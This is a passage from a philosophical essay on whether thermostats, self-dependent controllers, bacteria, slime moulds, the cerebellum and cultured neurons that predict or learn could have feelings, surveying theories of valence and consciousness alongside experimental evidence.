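Some researchers who connect feeling with survival think a machine could have both. In 2019, Antonio Damasio and Kingson Man proposed building robots from soft materials with many sensors. The robots would monitor their own condition and act to preserve it, and Damasio and Man thought they might have an equivalent of feeling. This is hard to reconcile with the importance Damasio later gave to exposed nerves, unless an artificial material could serve the same function.

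According to Berg's summary in *Why Learning Requires Feeling* (2026), the neuropsychologist Mark Solms holds that consciousness arises when automatic correction of prediction errors fails and a feeling has to guide behaviour. For example, we seldom notice our breathing until we are short of air. Solms has proposed building an artificial agent with several needs that it would have to rank as circumstances changed, and he thinks it might feel those needs.

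The failure of automatic control cannot be sufficient for feeling. When a boiler breaks down, the thermostat's automatic control has failed, but the thermostat has no other way to control the temperature. Solms's proposal therefore depends on what takes over. A program that detects the failure and selects another heater would take over in one sense, but it would not obviously need to feel anything.

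An engineer could build a very simple controller that, unlike an ordinary thermostat, keeps working only if it does its job reasonably well. Suppose the controller runs on a battery inside the imaginary room, and the temperature outside is −10 °C. If the room falls below 0 °C, the battery freezes and fails, and the controller stops. With the heater off, the room would cool from 20 °C to freezing in about 11 hours.

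### Valence as prediction error

Valence might signal how an organism is doing. Moncoucy, Dołęga and colleagues (2025), in *The value of consciousness*, argue that no animal can measure its own chances of surviving and reproducing, so pleasant and unpleasant feelings approximately signal what is good or bad for it. The animal can then weigh different kinds of feelings against each other. Rats, for example, will put up with cold to get tastier food.

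Some researchers make the stronger claim that valence is a particular quantity, related to prediction error, that a brain computes, but they disagree about which quantity. The choice matters in the original imaginary room, where the set point is 20 °C and the outside air is 5 °C. With the heater at full power, the room takes about 36 minutes to warm from 18 to 19 °C, which reduces the error from two degrees to one.

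The room's state is bad but improving throughout if valence is the negative of the error, and good throughout if valence is the rate at which the error falls. The table compares the two definitions, with the second measured in degrees per hour.

| Room | Error | Valence as the error reversed | Valence as the fall in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 °C and warming | 2 | −2 | +1.7 |
| 19 °C and warming | 1 | −1 | +1.6 |
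| 19 °C and cooling | 1 | −1 | −1.4 |
| 18 °C and steady | 2 | −2 | 0 |

Berg cites two versions of the second definition. In 2013, Mateus Joffily and Giorgio Coricelli identified valence with the rate at which free energy falls, and in 2017, Sander Van de Cruys identified it with the rate of change of prediction error. Both would explain why coming in from the cold can feel good before a person is warm. But a definition based only on change would give a steady toothache a valence of zero, even though it hurts. The first definition explains why the toothache hurts but makes the pleasure of warming up hard to explain. People may have two kinds of feeling, one that tracks their current state and another that tracks whether it is getting better or worse.

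A simple device can compute both quantities, and a PID controller already combines them when it extrapolates the error. If the room is at 19 °C and warming, extrapolating 20 minutes ahead gives an error of about 0.5 degrees, so the controller still treats the room as too cold. Extrapolating an hour ahead would give −0.6 degrees, so the controller would treat the room as too warm. If valence were this extrapolated error with its sign reversed, an engineer could change the state from bad to good by making the controller extrapolate further ahead.

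If valence is just either quantity, the controller has valence and therefore feels something. Rejecting that conclusion requires holding that the quantity is valence only under some further condition. Seth's account requires the quantity to concern the survival of the system that computes it, and Berg proposes a different condition.

### Berg on learning

Berg holds that valence is goal-relative prediction error in a system that uses the error to learn. Such a system has a goal, acts, evaluates whether the result brought it closer to the goal, and changes its behaviour accordingly. Berg identifies the evaluation with conscious experience. A thermostat evaluates the temperature but never changes its rule, because its designer did all the learning, so on Berg's view it feels nothing.

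The main argument is about the sign of a learner's error, which the learner needs, in addition to the size, to determine whether to do more or less of something. Berg claims that signed evaluation and felt valence have the same structure and causal role, and that we should treat them as one thing, as physicists did with heat and molecular motion. If we say that a system registers an outcome as bad, represents it as moving away from a goal and learns to avoid it, then in Berg's view we have already attributed negative valence to the system, so it is incoherent to deny that it feels anything.

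Much of the evidence comes from human pain. In one experiment, Ulrike Bingel and colleagues kept both a painful heat stimulus and the dose of a painkiller constant and changed only what participants expected. Positive expectations doubled the drug's benefit, while negative expectations abolished it. Berg also cites evidence that damage to the insular cortex impairs both people's awareness of signals from the body and their feelings. (Roger, the man who still felt pain after losing most of both insulae, suggests that the connection is looser than this.)

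These findings show that evaluation and feeling are closely connected in people, but not that they are identical, since evaluation might cause feeling or both might depend on the same brain processes. We know from the participants' reports that they felt pain, and we have no comparable evidence from a heating controller.

The argument from the sign is also hard to reconcile with Berg's view of thermostats. A thermostat makes a signed evaluation when it distinguishes too cold from too warm, and Berg agrees that it does this without feeling. Signed evaluation without feeling is therefore coherent. Berg can reply that only evaluation used for learning is felt, but the sign does not explain why learning should make that difference.

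Berg says that a fully expected punishment still feels bad because it thwarts a goal. But in the learning method Berg uses as an example, prediction errors drive learning. When a punishment is exactly as bad as expected, the error is zero and the system learns nothing. If feeling is the signal that drives learning, that punishment should feel like nothing, yet chronic pain suggests that expected pain can still feel bad.

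Under Berg's criterion, learning matters more for experience than predicting the consequences of one's actions. A Q-learning heating controller would have minimal experience while it updated its table, but the planner that compares eight plans would have none, because it never changes how it chooses. The Neurothermostat might have had experience while Mozer and colleagues trained its occupancy predictor, but not while it controlled the heating with a fixed model. Berg accepts that simple learning programs have minimal experience and draws the same conclusion about current AI systems during training.

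### Moffat on competing needs

*Perspectival Control Identity Theory* (Moffat, 2026) is about systems that have several needs and cannot meet them all at once. Unlike a system with one need, these systems must have a way to determine which need matters most at the moment. For example, an animal may be thirsty, cold and in danger at the same time.

The self-dependent controller can have this problem too. Suppose that its battery also powers the pump that sends hot water to the radiators, and that a solar panel recharges the battery by day. The controller must keep the battery from both freezing and running flat. An engineer might score its condition as

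V = −10/T − 10/c

where T is the room's temperature in degrees Celsius and c is the battery's charge as a percentage. The score drops steeply as either approaches zero. Another degree of warmth is worth about 10/T², and another percentage point of charge is worth about 10/c².

Suppose ten minutes of heating leaves the room 0.5 °C warmer than it would otherwise be and uses 1% of the charge. At 2 °C with half the charge left, the extra warmth is worth about 1.25 and the charge used only 0.004, so the controller should heat. At 10 °C with 5% left, the warmth is worth 0.05 and the charge used 0.4, so it should wait for the sun.

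Moffat calls these changing weights a stakes or urgency vector, and identifies consciousness with a particular way of using them. The system must combine its recent past, its predictions and its needs into a continuing internal signal, called a perspectival control state. The processes that choose actions, direct attention and control learning must all use this signal and affect it in turn. Information about urgency may reach them only through this signal.

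A bimetal thermostat fails this test because it has no competing needs and no shared signal. The self-dependent controller, as described, would also fail because it uses the score only to choose actions. An engineer could bring it much closer to passing by making the score also determine how often the controller reads each sensor and how quickly it learns.

Moffat's simple example is a program that moves around a grid, looking for food and water and avoiding fire and cold. Moffat treats such programs as a way to test the theory and does not claim that they are conscious. But if consciousness is identical to a perspectival control state, any program that has such a state must be conscious.

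The proposed tests involve changing the signal and observing what follows. In people, researchers could check whether colours that produce similar signals also look similar. In a grid program, the same test could show that the signal coordinates behaviour, but we would have no independent evidence of experience. Evidence from people would therefore have to support the identity before anyone could apply it to the program.

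According to Moffat, prediction matters in the theory only because it helps build the shared signal, and the theory does not identify it with experience. A predictive system makes many small errors that never affect its priorities, and on this view those errors are not felt.

### Khadangi on thermostats and bacteria

Khadangi (2026), in *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind*, asks what makes a physical process the one that bears the consequences of its own choices. The answer, called causal liability, has four conditions:

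- The process is physically continuous, with its later states arising from its earlier ones through an unbroken causal chain.
- It settles between alternatives itself, without an external controller doing so for it.
- Its choices alter the conditions under which it later chooses.
- The consequences stay within the same causal history, so no substitute bears them in its place.

Khadangi makes two claims about processes that meet these conditions. The weaker claim is that they are the right candidates to consider when we ask what might be conscious. The stronger claim, which Khadangi calls a conjecture, is that meeting the conditions is necessary and sufficient for a minimal form of experience. The preprint's experiments on language models test only the weaker claim.

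Khadangi thinks a conventional thermostat fails the conditions because someone could replace it with an equivalent one without interrupting any history built up inside it. Controllers that keep learning and bacteria are harder cases. If they meet the conditions, the stronger claim implies that they have minimal experience, and Khadangi refuses to add a complexity requirement just to exclude them. An animal's body might contain several such subjects.

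Khadangi's treatment of thermostats does not fit well with another example, in which two identical programs, Mirror and Heir, start in the same state. An outside system repeatedly shuts Mirror down and starts a new process from stored records, while Heir runs continuously and manages the resources it depends on. Khadangi says that Mirror lacks liability because the replacements actually happen, and that an unused backup would make no difference. By that reasoning, a spare thermostat in a drawer should make no difference to the one on the wall.

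Each time the wall thermostat turns on the heater, it changes the temperature of its own strip, which determines when it will switch again. Khadangi says that changing a later input is not enough, so the third condition must require some change in the device itself. But Khadangi also counts changes in available resources and does not require long-term learning. The self-dependent controller therefore seems to qualify, because every decision to heat uses charge that it may need later. Either this very simple device has minimal experience, or the third condition needs to be stricter.

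### Bennett on valence and causal identity

In his doctoral thesis, *How to Build Conscious Machines* (2025), the computer scientist Michael Timothy Bennett argues that valence begins in single cells as simple attraction and repulsion, which combine in larger organisms into complex patterns he calls tapestries of valence. These patterns classify things by the good or bad states they cause, forming categories he calls causal identities. For example, an animal might group together different plants that sting.

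Bennett proposes that the qualities of experience are these patterns of valence. If so, an animal's judgement that cold is bad is part of what the cold feels like, not a later response to a neutral sensation. He holds that phenomenal consciousness begins when a system has a "first-order self", which it can learn as a pattern for itself. Conscious access for communication comes later, with a second-order self.

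Attraction and repulsion in a single cell therefore need not be felt. They are valence only in a thinner sense, and the theory has to explain how combining them produces something felt. A heating program that distinguishes between warmth its own heater produces and warmth someone else causes might have a crude causal category for itself, but no tapestry of valence underlying it. Bennett also argues that living things are more adaptable than computers because they adapt at more levels, from cells upwards, whereas the heating program may learn while running on a chip that does not. This is close to Seth's point about neurons, although Bennett thinks people could build a conscious machine and sets out how.

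### Whether the need belongs to the device

The self-dependent controller's set point is different from its need. The engineer chose 20 °C for the people who use the room, but the battery must stay above freezing because of its chemistry, whatever the set point is. If the engineer changed the set point to −5 °C, the battery would freeze and the controller would stop without registering an error. The controller therefore needs warmth only in the sense that a car needs oil, which is that it stops working without it.

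The need could affect control if the engineer added a rule that overrides the set point whenever the forecast falls below 3 °C. Jonas could still say that the rule serves the engineer's purpose, since the engineer wrote it to protect the equipment. But a baby did not choose to need warmth either, and natural selection shaped the responses that protect the baby. Moffat accepts that a designer can supply a machine's needs as physiology supplies an animal's.

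Suppose an engineer gives a thousand controllers random override temperatures, leaves them running, and each winter copies the ones that survive. After several winters, nearly all would protect their batteries, although nobody had chosen those temperatures. It would be surprising if one of these controllers felt the cold while an identical one, whose temperature an engineer had typed in, did not. Where a goal came from may help us decide whose purpose it serves, but it seems a poor guide to whether the device feels anything.

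A better reply for Jonas and Seth is that the controller has very little at stake. If its battery fails, the chip, sensors and program remain intact, and someone can fit a new battery and start it again. In a cell, almost every part depends on the others to keep replacing it. An engineer could reduce this difference by building a controller that repaired its own wiring and made its own batteries. With each added ability, its needs would become more like an organism's, but no single addition would be an obvious point for feeling to begin.

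Plants have such needs. They grow and repair themselves, and they die if they fail to. If Damasio and Damasio are right that plants feel nothing, then a controller might also feel nothing, even if it maintained itself as thoroughly as a plant does. Anyone who thinks such needs are sufficient for feeling has to accept that plants feel.

It is also uncertain whether every sensation has to be good or bad. Moncoucy and colleagues describe people with pain asymbolia, who can tell where they are injured but say they no longer care. Their reports suggest that a person can feel something without minding it. If so, a thermostat might feel the cold even if, as Cleeremans says, it does not care about it. But these patients' bodies still have needs, so their experience is weak evidence about a device that has none.

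## Organisms and brain parts that predict, and whether they feel

A living thing that predicted without feeling anything would show that prediction is not sufficient for experience. Bacteria, slime moulds, the human cerebellum and neurons grown in a dish have all seemed possible examples. To qualify, each would have to contain a prediction in roughly the sense that the heating planner does. Experiments can test for this, but it is much harder to show that something feels nothing.

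### Bacteria that prepare for the gut

When an animal swallows the bacterium *Escherichia coli*, the bacterium warms up almost at once but runs out of oxygen later, as it moves further into the gut. *Predictive Behavior Within Microbial Genetic Networks* (Tagkopoulos, Liu and Tavazoie, 2008) proposed that *E. coli* uses the warmth as an early warning and starts changing its metabolism before the oxygen is gone.

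They began with a simulation to test whether networks of chemical reactions could prepare for events. Simulated cells with random networks of genes and proteins competed for food in nine environments, where signals carried information about when food would arrive. Cells used energy to make the protein that harvested food, so they did best by making it only when food was due. In one of the hardest environments, food appeared shortly after either of two signals, but not when both occurred together. Some cells evolved to handle this rule. The best network had 31 links, of which only 11 were essential.

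The timing in this network came from a protein with two opposite effects. While the first signal lasted, the protein made the cell build up an inactive form of the harvesting protein but blocked the step that would activate it. When the signal ended, the blocking protein quickly broke down and the stored protein became active, just as the food arrived. The second signal worked through a similar protein, and when both signals were present, each inactivated the other's protein. The delay depended on how long the blocking protein took to break down, which mutations could adjust, and no part of the network calculated when food would come.

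Tagkopoulos and colleagues then warmed real *E. coli* from 25 to 37 °C while keeping oxygen plentiful. The bacteria turned down genes for respiration with oxygen and turned up genes for an enzyme suited to low oxygen. This would have been a mistake if they were only correcting for changes that had already happened. Across the genome, the effects of warming correlated with the effects of losing oxygen at 0.39, compared with 0.11 for osmotic stress and −0.06 for ultraviolet light, so the bacteria were probably not just showing a general reaction to stress.

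To test whether some unavoidable fact of chemistry makes warmth and lack of oxygen have similar effects, Tagkopoulos and colleagues bred the bacteria with the usual order reversed, so that oxygen arrived 40 minutes after the warmth. In fewer than 100 generations, the bacteria's growth rate in warm, oxygen-rich conditions rose by more than half. The correlation between the two responses, measured 16 minutes after warming, was 0.53 in the original strain and 0.19 in the evolved one. Evolution can also create such links. Mahilkar, Venkataraman and colleagues (2022), in *Experimental Evolution of Anticipatory Regulation in Escherichia coli*, produced one over about 850 generations by alternating the sugar rhamnose with the weedkiller paraquat.

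It is less certain that the natural link evolved as a preparation. Loss of oxygen also switched on the bacteria's heat-shock genes, although bacteria entering the gut meet the heat first. Tagkopoulos and colleagues suggest that the two signals also help a bacterium identify its present surroundings, and they acknowledge that some other pattern in the wild might explain the correlation. Yeast provides a clearer example. According to *Natural Variation in Preparation for Nutrient Depletion Reveals a Cost–Benefit Tradeoff*, the early stresses of fermentation make domesticated yeast resistant to the later ones, but not the reverse, as should be the case if the response is a preparation. Evidence from *E. coli* also accumulated slowly. *Understanding the Formation and Mechanism of Anticipatory Responses in Escherichia coli*, published in 2022, counted only two earlier studies that reported anticipation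 in the species.

If *E. coli* does prepare for the gut, each bacterium does so by responding to warmth with a fixed rule, much as a feedforward heating controller responds to the weather outside. The bacterium does not revise the rule when the oxygen fails to disappear, and as far as anyone knows, no part of it represents how much oxygen there will be in 20 minutes. The rule evolved over many generations and the bacterium did not learn it, so the bacterium is a Darwinian creature in Dennett's sense. Even if we were sure that *E. coli* felt nothing, Friston could say that it lacks the kind of prediction he has in mind, which concerns the consequences of a system's own actions.

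Other bacteria respond to trends. *The cognitive cell* describes *Myxococcus xanthus*, whose cells gather into spore-forming structures called fruiting bodies. A drop in nutrients is enough to trigger this, although biologists long assumed it took starvation, and the process stops if nutrients recover. Responding to a drop is closer to the derivative term of a PID controller, which acts on how fast a measurement is changing.

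### How much a cell knows about temperature

*E. coli* also swims towards temperatures that suit it. In *The Cell as a Thermostat*, Bray (2012) finds a temperature sensor, an output switch and an external control in both the bacterium and a thermostat. Nutrients also affect which way the bacterium swims. In the cold it swims towards heat, but Paulick and colleagues explain that it may swim towards colder areas if it detects both serine and aspartate, which it uses to build proteins.

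Bray thinks the important difference between a thermostat and a bacterium is where their information comes from. A thermostat embodies what its makers understand about the seasons and comfortable rooms. A bacterium assembles itself using information its ancestors acquired through evolution, which Bray considers far richer than a thermostat's and closer to the "knowledge" that higher animals have about the world. Bray may well be right about knowledge, but a thermostat with much more information about rooms would not obviously be any more able to feel warmth. The origin of the information does not settle whether a system feels either, for the same reason that it seemed not to matter whether an engineer or selection had set a controller's override temperature.

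The psychologist Arthur Reber proposed in 2016 that every living cell, including bacteria, is conscious. He and his colleagues cite bacteria's ability to anticipate events, among other abilities, as evidence. Robinson, Mallatt and colleagues (2024), in *Cell consciousness*, reply that the association between warmth and low oxygen is "hardwired" in the genome. No individual bacterium learned it, so in their view it is not evidence of consciousness, or even of cognition. They treat swimming the same way. A bacterium finds food by comparing the chemicals around it now with those it met a moment ago, which requires short-term memory, but a few molecular reactions account for the whole process.

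Robinson and colleagues are right that anticipation in bacteria isn't evidence that they feel, because natural selection would have produced it whether or not bacteria felt anything. They go too far when they conclude that a simple set of equations leaves "no place for consciousness". As with the thermostat, a complete mechanical explanation removes one reason to attribute experience but doesn't give a reason to deny it. Their better argument is that damage to particular parts of the human brain changes or eliminates consciousness, and electrical stimulation of some parts produces experiences. This shows that human experience depends on the brain, but it can't show directly that things without brains have no experience.

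### A slime mould that slows down on schedule

The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* comes closer to predicting within its own lifetime. *Thoughts from the forest floor* describes it as a single cell with millions of nuclei that can spread over hundreds of square centimetres. It crawls more slowly in cool, dry air. In *Amoebae Anticipate Periodic Events*, Saigusa, Tero and colleagues (2008) placed pieces of slime mould in narrow lanes at 26 °C and 90% humidity. Three times, at regular intervals, they lowered the temperature to 23 °C and the humidity to 60% for ten minutes. After the third time, they kept conditions favourable.

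Many of the slime moulds nevertheless slowed down when the next cold spell would have come. With hourly spells, 30% slowed on schedule once, 20% twice and 10% three times, while 40% did not. Saigusa and colleagues saw similar responses at every interval they tried, from 30 to 90 minutes. Several hours later, when the rhythm had disappeared, a single cold spell brought it back in between a third and two thirds of the slime moulds, depending on when the spell came. This happened only with the hourly rhythm, so the researchers were unsure whether to call it recall.

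To explain the results, they proposed that the cell contains many chemical cycles that run at different speeds. If θ is how far a cycle has progressed, from 0 to 1, it changes at the rate

dθ/dt = ω + εH sin(2πθ) + noise

where ω is the cycle's own speed. H is 1 during a cold spell and 0 otherwise, and ε sets how strongly the cold affects the cycle. The cold pushes every cycle towards the point θ = 0.5, where it slows the slime mould most. Hourly cold spells therefore bring the cycles that take about an hour into step.

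Suppose three cycles take 50, 60 and 70 minutes, and all were at their slowest point during the last cold spell. An hour later, the 60-minute cycle is at its slowest point again and the other two are within ten minutes of theirs, so the slime mould slows down. The gap grows to 20 minutes after two hours and 30 after three, so the dips in speed become shallower and then vanish. But the cell has many cycles of each length, and those of the same length stay in step, so one more cold spell can realign the groups and restore the rhythm.

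On this account, the slime mould's anticipation runs without current input, as a clock does, which meets one of the tests for a contained prediction. But if the cold fails to arrive, the cycles drift apart at the same rate as before, so the rhythm fades without any response to the error. Nothing in the model compares possible actions. An engineer could build the same mechanism from a row of pendulums that a cold draught nudges into step, and it would be surprising if the pendulums felt the cold.

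The finding may extend to other cells, but the evidence is limited. In *Anticipation of periodic events influences cell motility in amoeba proteus* (2026), Mueller, Martin and colleagues exposed 21 amoebae to four flashes of blue light, which slows the flow of material inside the cell. When the first omitted flash was due, the median speed of the flow fell from 23 to 16 micrometres per second. It did not change significantly when the second and third were due.

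Mueller and colleagues also counted individual responses and concluded that about a third of the amoebae kept the rhythm through all three omitted flashes. They counted an amoeba as anticipating a flash if its speed over its slowest three seconds or so was more than 20% below its typical speed just before. Ordinary fluctuations can meet that standard. In the published data for each cell, 12 of the 21 amoebae met it at least once before any exposure to light. Eight met it at the second omitted flash, the same number as in the second period before the experiment began. The researchers who measured the speeds also knew which part of the experiment they were measuring. The slowing at the first omitted flash may be real, but it is doubtful that the amoebae remembered the rhythm for longer.

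Some writers nevertheless treat anticipation as a sign of awareness in single cells. *Intelligence, Cognition, and Language of Green Plants* cites the slime mould when discussing whether cells can be conscious. It starts from a definition of consciousness as basically "awareness of the outside world" and holds that any organism that senses and responds has some of this awareness. But a thermostat also senses and responds, so "consciousness" in this sense means only sensitivity.

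### People without a cerebellum

The cerebellum, which is at the back of the brain and contains about four fifths of its neurons, is a much better example of something that predicts. Many neuroscientists think it contains forward models, which take a copy of a command to the muscles and predict what the movement will feel like. In 1998, Sarah-Jayne Blakemore, Daniel Wolpert and Chris Frith used this idea to explain why people can't tickle themselves. They scanned volunteers' brains while a piece of foam touched one palm, moved either by the volunteer's other hand or by an experimenter. The touch tickled less when the volunteers produced it themselves, and activity in the cerebellum also differed. The researchers proposed that the cerebellum predicts the touch and that the brain uses the prediction to weaken the sensation.

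The cerebellum also helps people learn from errors. Someone who throws darts while wearing prisms that shift the view sideways misses at first but improves within a few dozen throws. Many patients with cerebellar damage hardly improve at all. Their movements overshoot, they walk unsteadily, and their speech is often slurred.

These patients are plainly conscious. In 2014, doctors in China described a 24-year-old woman who had been born without a cerebellum. She had not walked unaided until she was seven, and still walked unsteadily, but she was married and had a daughter. She had come to hospital complaining of dizziness and nausea, which is strong evidence that she had experiences. Jeremy Schmahmann and Janet Sherman reported in 1998 that damage to the cerebellum can also impair planning, language and spatial reasoning in some patients, or leave them with blunted or inappropriate emotions.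 Such patients still see, hear and feel pain.

People can therefore have experience without the cerebellum's predictions. Key and colleagues relied on this when they argued that awareness requires more than one forward model. Experience might still require some kind of prediction, since other parts of the brain predict too, and a person born without a cerebellum has had a lifetime to develop substitutes.

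The evidence from these patients also does not show that the cerebellum itself feels nothing. If one person leaves a crowded room, the others remain conscious, but that does not mean the person who left was unconscious. The usual reason for thinking that the cerebellum has no experience is that people never report any that depends on it in the way that sight depends on the visual cortex. But people could report an experience in the cerebellum only if the parts of the brain that produce speech had access to it. Experience without such access seems unlikely, but reports cannot rule it out, just as they cannot rule out Chalmers's suggestion that unconscious processing might belong to a second subject.

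### Learning across a gap

Conditioning is a simple way to study prediction in people who can say what they notice. A typical experiment pairs a tone with a puff of air to the eye. After enough pairings, the person blinks when the tone sounds, before the air arrives. In delay conditioning, the tone is still sounding when the puff comes. In trace conditioning, the tone stops some time before the puff, so the nervous system has to retain some trace of it.

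Delay conditioning needs very little of the brain. *What Is It Like to Be a Bass?*, which examines the evidence about pain in fish, lists simple conditioning in isolated spinal cords, in rabbits and guinea pigs whose higher brain had been removed or disconnected, and in sleeping people. Cats without a midbrain or forebrain slowly learned that one tone predicted a shock and another did not, and they learned the new rule when the experimenters switched the tones. It also lists single-celled *Paramecia*, which learned to jerk backwards at a vibration that had preceded a shock. Pea seedlings reportedly learned to grow towards a breeze that predicted light, but other researchers could not replicate this.

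Some of this learning was very limited. *In Search of the Origins of Consciousness* notes that in the experiments on rats with severed spinal cords, the signal was a small electric shock, which already caused a reflex. It is still an open question whether an animal could, without awareness, master more flexible forms of learning, such as the "unlimited associative learning" that some biologists regard as a marker of consciousness.

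In 1998, Robert Clark and Larry Squire compared delay and trace conditioning in healthy volunteers and in patients with amnesia caused by damage that included the hippocampus, a brain region needed to form new memories of events. In the trace versions, the gap between the signal and the puff of air lasted between half a second and one second. They then tested whether each person had noticed that the signal came before the puff.

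| Participants | Delay conditioning | Trace conditioning |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers who noticed the relation | Learned | Learned |
| Volunteers who did not notice it | Learned | Did not learn |
| Patients with amnesia | Learned | Did not learn |

Clark and Squire concluded that trace conditioning requires conscious knowledge of the relation, and suggested it as a possible way to study awareness in animals. Their results make sense if a brain needs conscious memory to connect two events separated in time. The results might also appeal to Friston, because a system that connects such events has to represent more than the present moment.

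But "awareness" in this experiment means knowing that one event follows another. Volunteers who didn't notice the relation still heard the signal and felt the puff of air. When they learned to blink at the right time, they were having experiences even though they didn't know they were predicting the puff. The patients with amnesia failed at trace conditioning while fully conscious, so a creature that cannot learn to link events across a gap in time may still feel a great deal.

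### Vegetative patients and sea slugs

If trace conditioning requires awareness, it might reveal awareness in people who cannot speak or move. After a severe brain injury, some patients sleep and wake but show no sign of awareness. Doctors call this a vegetative state or, as in *The diagnostic and prognostic value of auditory statistical learning ability*, unresponsive wakefulness syndrome. Patients in a minimally conscious state show some reproducible signs of awareness, such as following a command. For a long time there was little evidence that vegetative patients could learn. *Does any aspect of mind survive brain damage* found few controlled studies, and the learning they reported was habituation, in which a response such as blinking fades when a stimulus is repeated.

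In 2009, Tristan Bekinschtein and colleagues reported trace conditioning in patients with these disorders, some of them vegetative. The patients heard a tone and then, after a gap, received a puff of air to the eye. Muscle activity around the eye increased as the puff approached, much more after the tone that predicted a puff than after another sound. Healthy volunteers under the anaesthetic propofol did not learn. Patients who learned were more likely to recover later.

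These patients could have been aware without being able to show it, or trace conditioning might not require awareness. The results from anaesthesia and recovery favour hidden awareness a little, but not decisively, because patients with less damage to the cortex might both learn better and recover more often, whether or not they were aware during the test. There is independent evidence that doctors sometimes miss awareness. *Neuropsychology of Consciousness* describes patients who could not move but changed their brain activity in response to commands, which led doctors to revise some diagnoses. One patient diagnosed as vegetative passed the tennis test that Friston mentions, though some critics thought the words might have triggered her brain activity automatically.

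Trace conditioning is harder to treat as a general sign of consciousness because sea slugs show it. The sea slug *Aplysia* has about 20,000 neurons and no hippocampus, yet it can learn that a light touch comes shortly before a shock and withdraw more strongly when touched. In 2011, Bekinschtein and colleagues reviewed such evidence and noted that virtually all animals, including sea slugs, show trace conditioning, and that people may sometimes acquire it from stimuli they do not consciously perceive. They still considered it one of the best available tests of conscious processing when a person cannot report anything.

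Both judgements can be right, because a test may work in one kind of system and fail in another. In people, trace conditioning seems to depend on the same system as conscious memory, so success is evidence about that system. In a sea slug, a lasting chemical change in a few neurons might be enough for it. A heating controller could learn that a draught arrives two seconds after the front door opens. It would need to store only when the door last opened, and nobody would take its success as a sign that it consciously remembered the door.

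### Neurons that learned to play Pong

Unlike the heating planner, which is organised to predict but made of ordinary electronics, a culture of neurons is made of the same material as a brain but has little of a brain's organisation. In 2022, Brett Kagan of the Melbourne company Cortical Labs and colleagues, including Friston, reported that cultures of human and mouse neurons had learned to play a simplified version of the video game Pong.

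The neurons grew on a chip covered with electrodes. Some electrodes stimulated the neurons in a pattern that depended on the ball's position, and the chip moved the paddle according to the activity of neurons in other areas. The neurons received a short, regular burst of stimulation when the paddle hit the ball and several seconds of irregular stimulation when it missed. Kagan and colleagues reasoned from Friston's theory that the neurons would change their activity in ways that made their input more predictable, so the paddle would hit the ball more often.

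In 20-minute sessions, rallies were longer on average after the first five minutes. The improvement was modest, and the cultures still played poorly. Cultures that received no feedback did not improve.

The results are consistent with Friston's theory, but a simpler process might also explain them. Irregular stimulation could disturb the connections between neurons, while regular stimulation changed them little. Patterns of activity that led to hits would then tend to last longer than those that led to misses. A culture could improve in this way without predicting where the ball was going, just as a Q-learning controller can improve without forecasting the temperature. Better performance therefore does not show that the neurons contained a prediction in the strict sense.

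The dispute that followed was mostly about the word "sentience". The paper's title said that the neurons exhibit it, and Kagan and colleagues defined it as being responsive to sensory impressions through adaptive internal processes. In 2023, Fuat Balcı and a large group of other neuroscientists objected in the same journal that the experiment did not justify talk of sentience or intelligence. Kagan and colleagues replied that they had defined their terms and had not claimed that the cultures were conscious, and they called for clearer shared terms in the field.

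The reply is fair in that the definition doesn't mention feeling. But most people understand sentience as the capacity to feel, and they care about it for that reason. The definition is also so broad that the simulated cruise control that adjusts its own gains would count as sentient, because it responds to its sensors through adaptive internal processes. The experiment shows that cultured neurons can adapt to feedback, but not whether they feel anything. Searle would find it harder to rule out experience in these neurons than in a thermostat, because they might have some of the causal powers of a brain, but he could say that producing experience takes more than a thin layer of neurons.

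### What a missing report can show

Many of these experiments show prediction, or at least preparation, without any report of experience. To conclude that there was no experience, we must assume that a system with experience would report it or give some equivalent sign. That assumption is clearly wrong for bacteria, which could not report an experience if they had one. It is doubtful for the cerebellum, which cannot report anything on its own, and it has proved wrong for some patients who seemed to be vegetative.

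Tests that use a sign other than speech have the same difficulty. In *Intelligence without neurons*, Nick (2021) proposes a non-verbal version of Alan Turing's test for plants, which would compare their performance with that of a system known to have the ability in question. It might distinguish a flexible response from a fixed one. But Nick also accepts that learning is possible without consciousness, and researchers would still need a reason to think that the performance they chose accompanies experience in plants.

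The most informative evidence comes from people who can report their experiences. *What Is It Like to Be a Bass?* notes that people can learn to associate a picture with a shock even when another image follows so quickly that they are unaware of the first. People with blindsight can do the same with things they say they cannot see. These people understand the question and readily report other experiences, so their denials are much stronger evidence than a bacterium's lack of reports. The best explanation is probably that their brains predict the shock from a picture they do not experience.

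Even here, under Block's distinction, the person may briefly experience the picture without the experience becoming available for report. The person is also conscious throughout, feels the shocks and sees the rest of the room. The evidence therefore counts against the claim that every prediction in a human brain comes with an experience of what the prediction is based on. It does not show whether a whole organism or device could predict without experiencing anything.

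## What theories of consciousness say about very small systems

A theory of consciousness might tell us whether a system has experience even when the system cannot report any. Researchers developed most current theories to explain why people consciously see some things and miss others, but many appeal to a general feature, such as feedback, that a device could share with a brain. If such a feature were sufficient for experience, we could test a heating controller by looking for it. But very small systems often have these features, so the test would attribute experience to many of them.

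### The small network argument

In *Consciousness & the small network argument*, Herzog, Esfeld and Gerstner (2007) worked out how few neurons are needed for several features that researchers had linked to consciousness. Two neurons that send signals to each other have recurrent processing, and three interconnected neurons can fire in synchrony. Seven neurons are enough for a competitive network with three inputs, three competitors and one neuron that regulates the competition. A thermostat links perception to action in a loop, and its part of the loop needs only a sensory neuron connected to an output neuron. If any of these features were sufficient for consciousness, a network of seven neurons or fewer would be conscious, which hardly anyone believes.

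Herzog and colleagues think the usual further requirements, such as attention, computational ability and size, don't explain why a very small network would lack consciousness. A small network can have a form of attention if a second group of neurons sends it one extra input. A pocket calculator is better than most people at finding the square root of 2, but it is presumably not conscious. There is no obvious reason why a row of ten billion neurons, each connected only to its two neighbours, should be more conscious than a row of three.

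Herzog and colleagues describe nine neurons that would score well on the measure of complexity Giulio Tononi and Gerald Edelman proposed in 1998. The measure is high for a group of neurons with many possible states and only loose connections to its surroundings. The nine neurons form three clusters of three, with very weak links between clusters, and each neuron's state consists of p binary digits. The neurons in a cluster settle the first digit by majority vote in 100 milliseconds, and each later digit takes half as long as the one before, so they agree on all the digits in under 200 milliseconds, however large p is. With ten digits, each neuron has 1,024 possible states.

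Even if the argument is sound, feedback or complexity could still be necessary for experience. The argument is also no objection to Key and colleagues, who claim only that their architecture is necessary, or to anyone who, like Chalmers, takes seriously the possibility that a thermostat has experience.

Doerig, Schurger and Herzog (2020), in *Hard criteria for empirical theories of consciousness*, made the argument one of four tests, which they applied to 13 theories:

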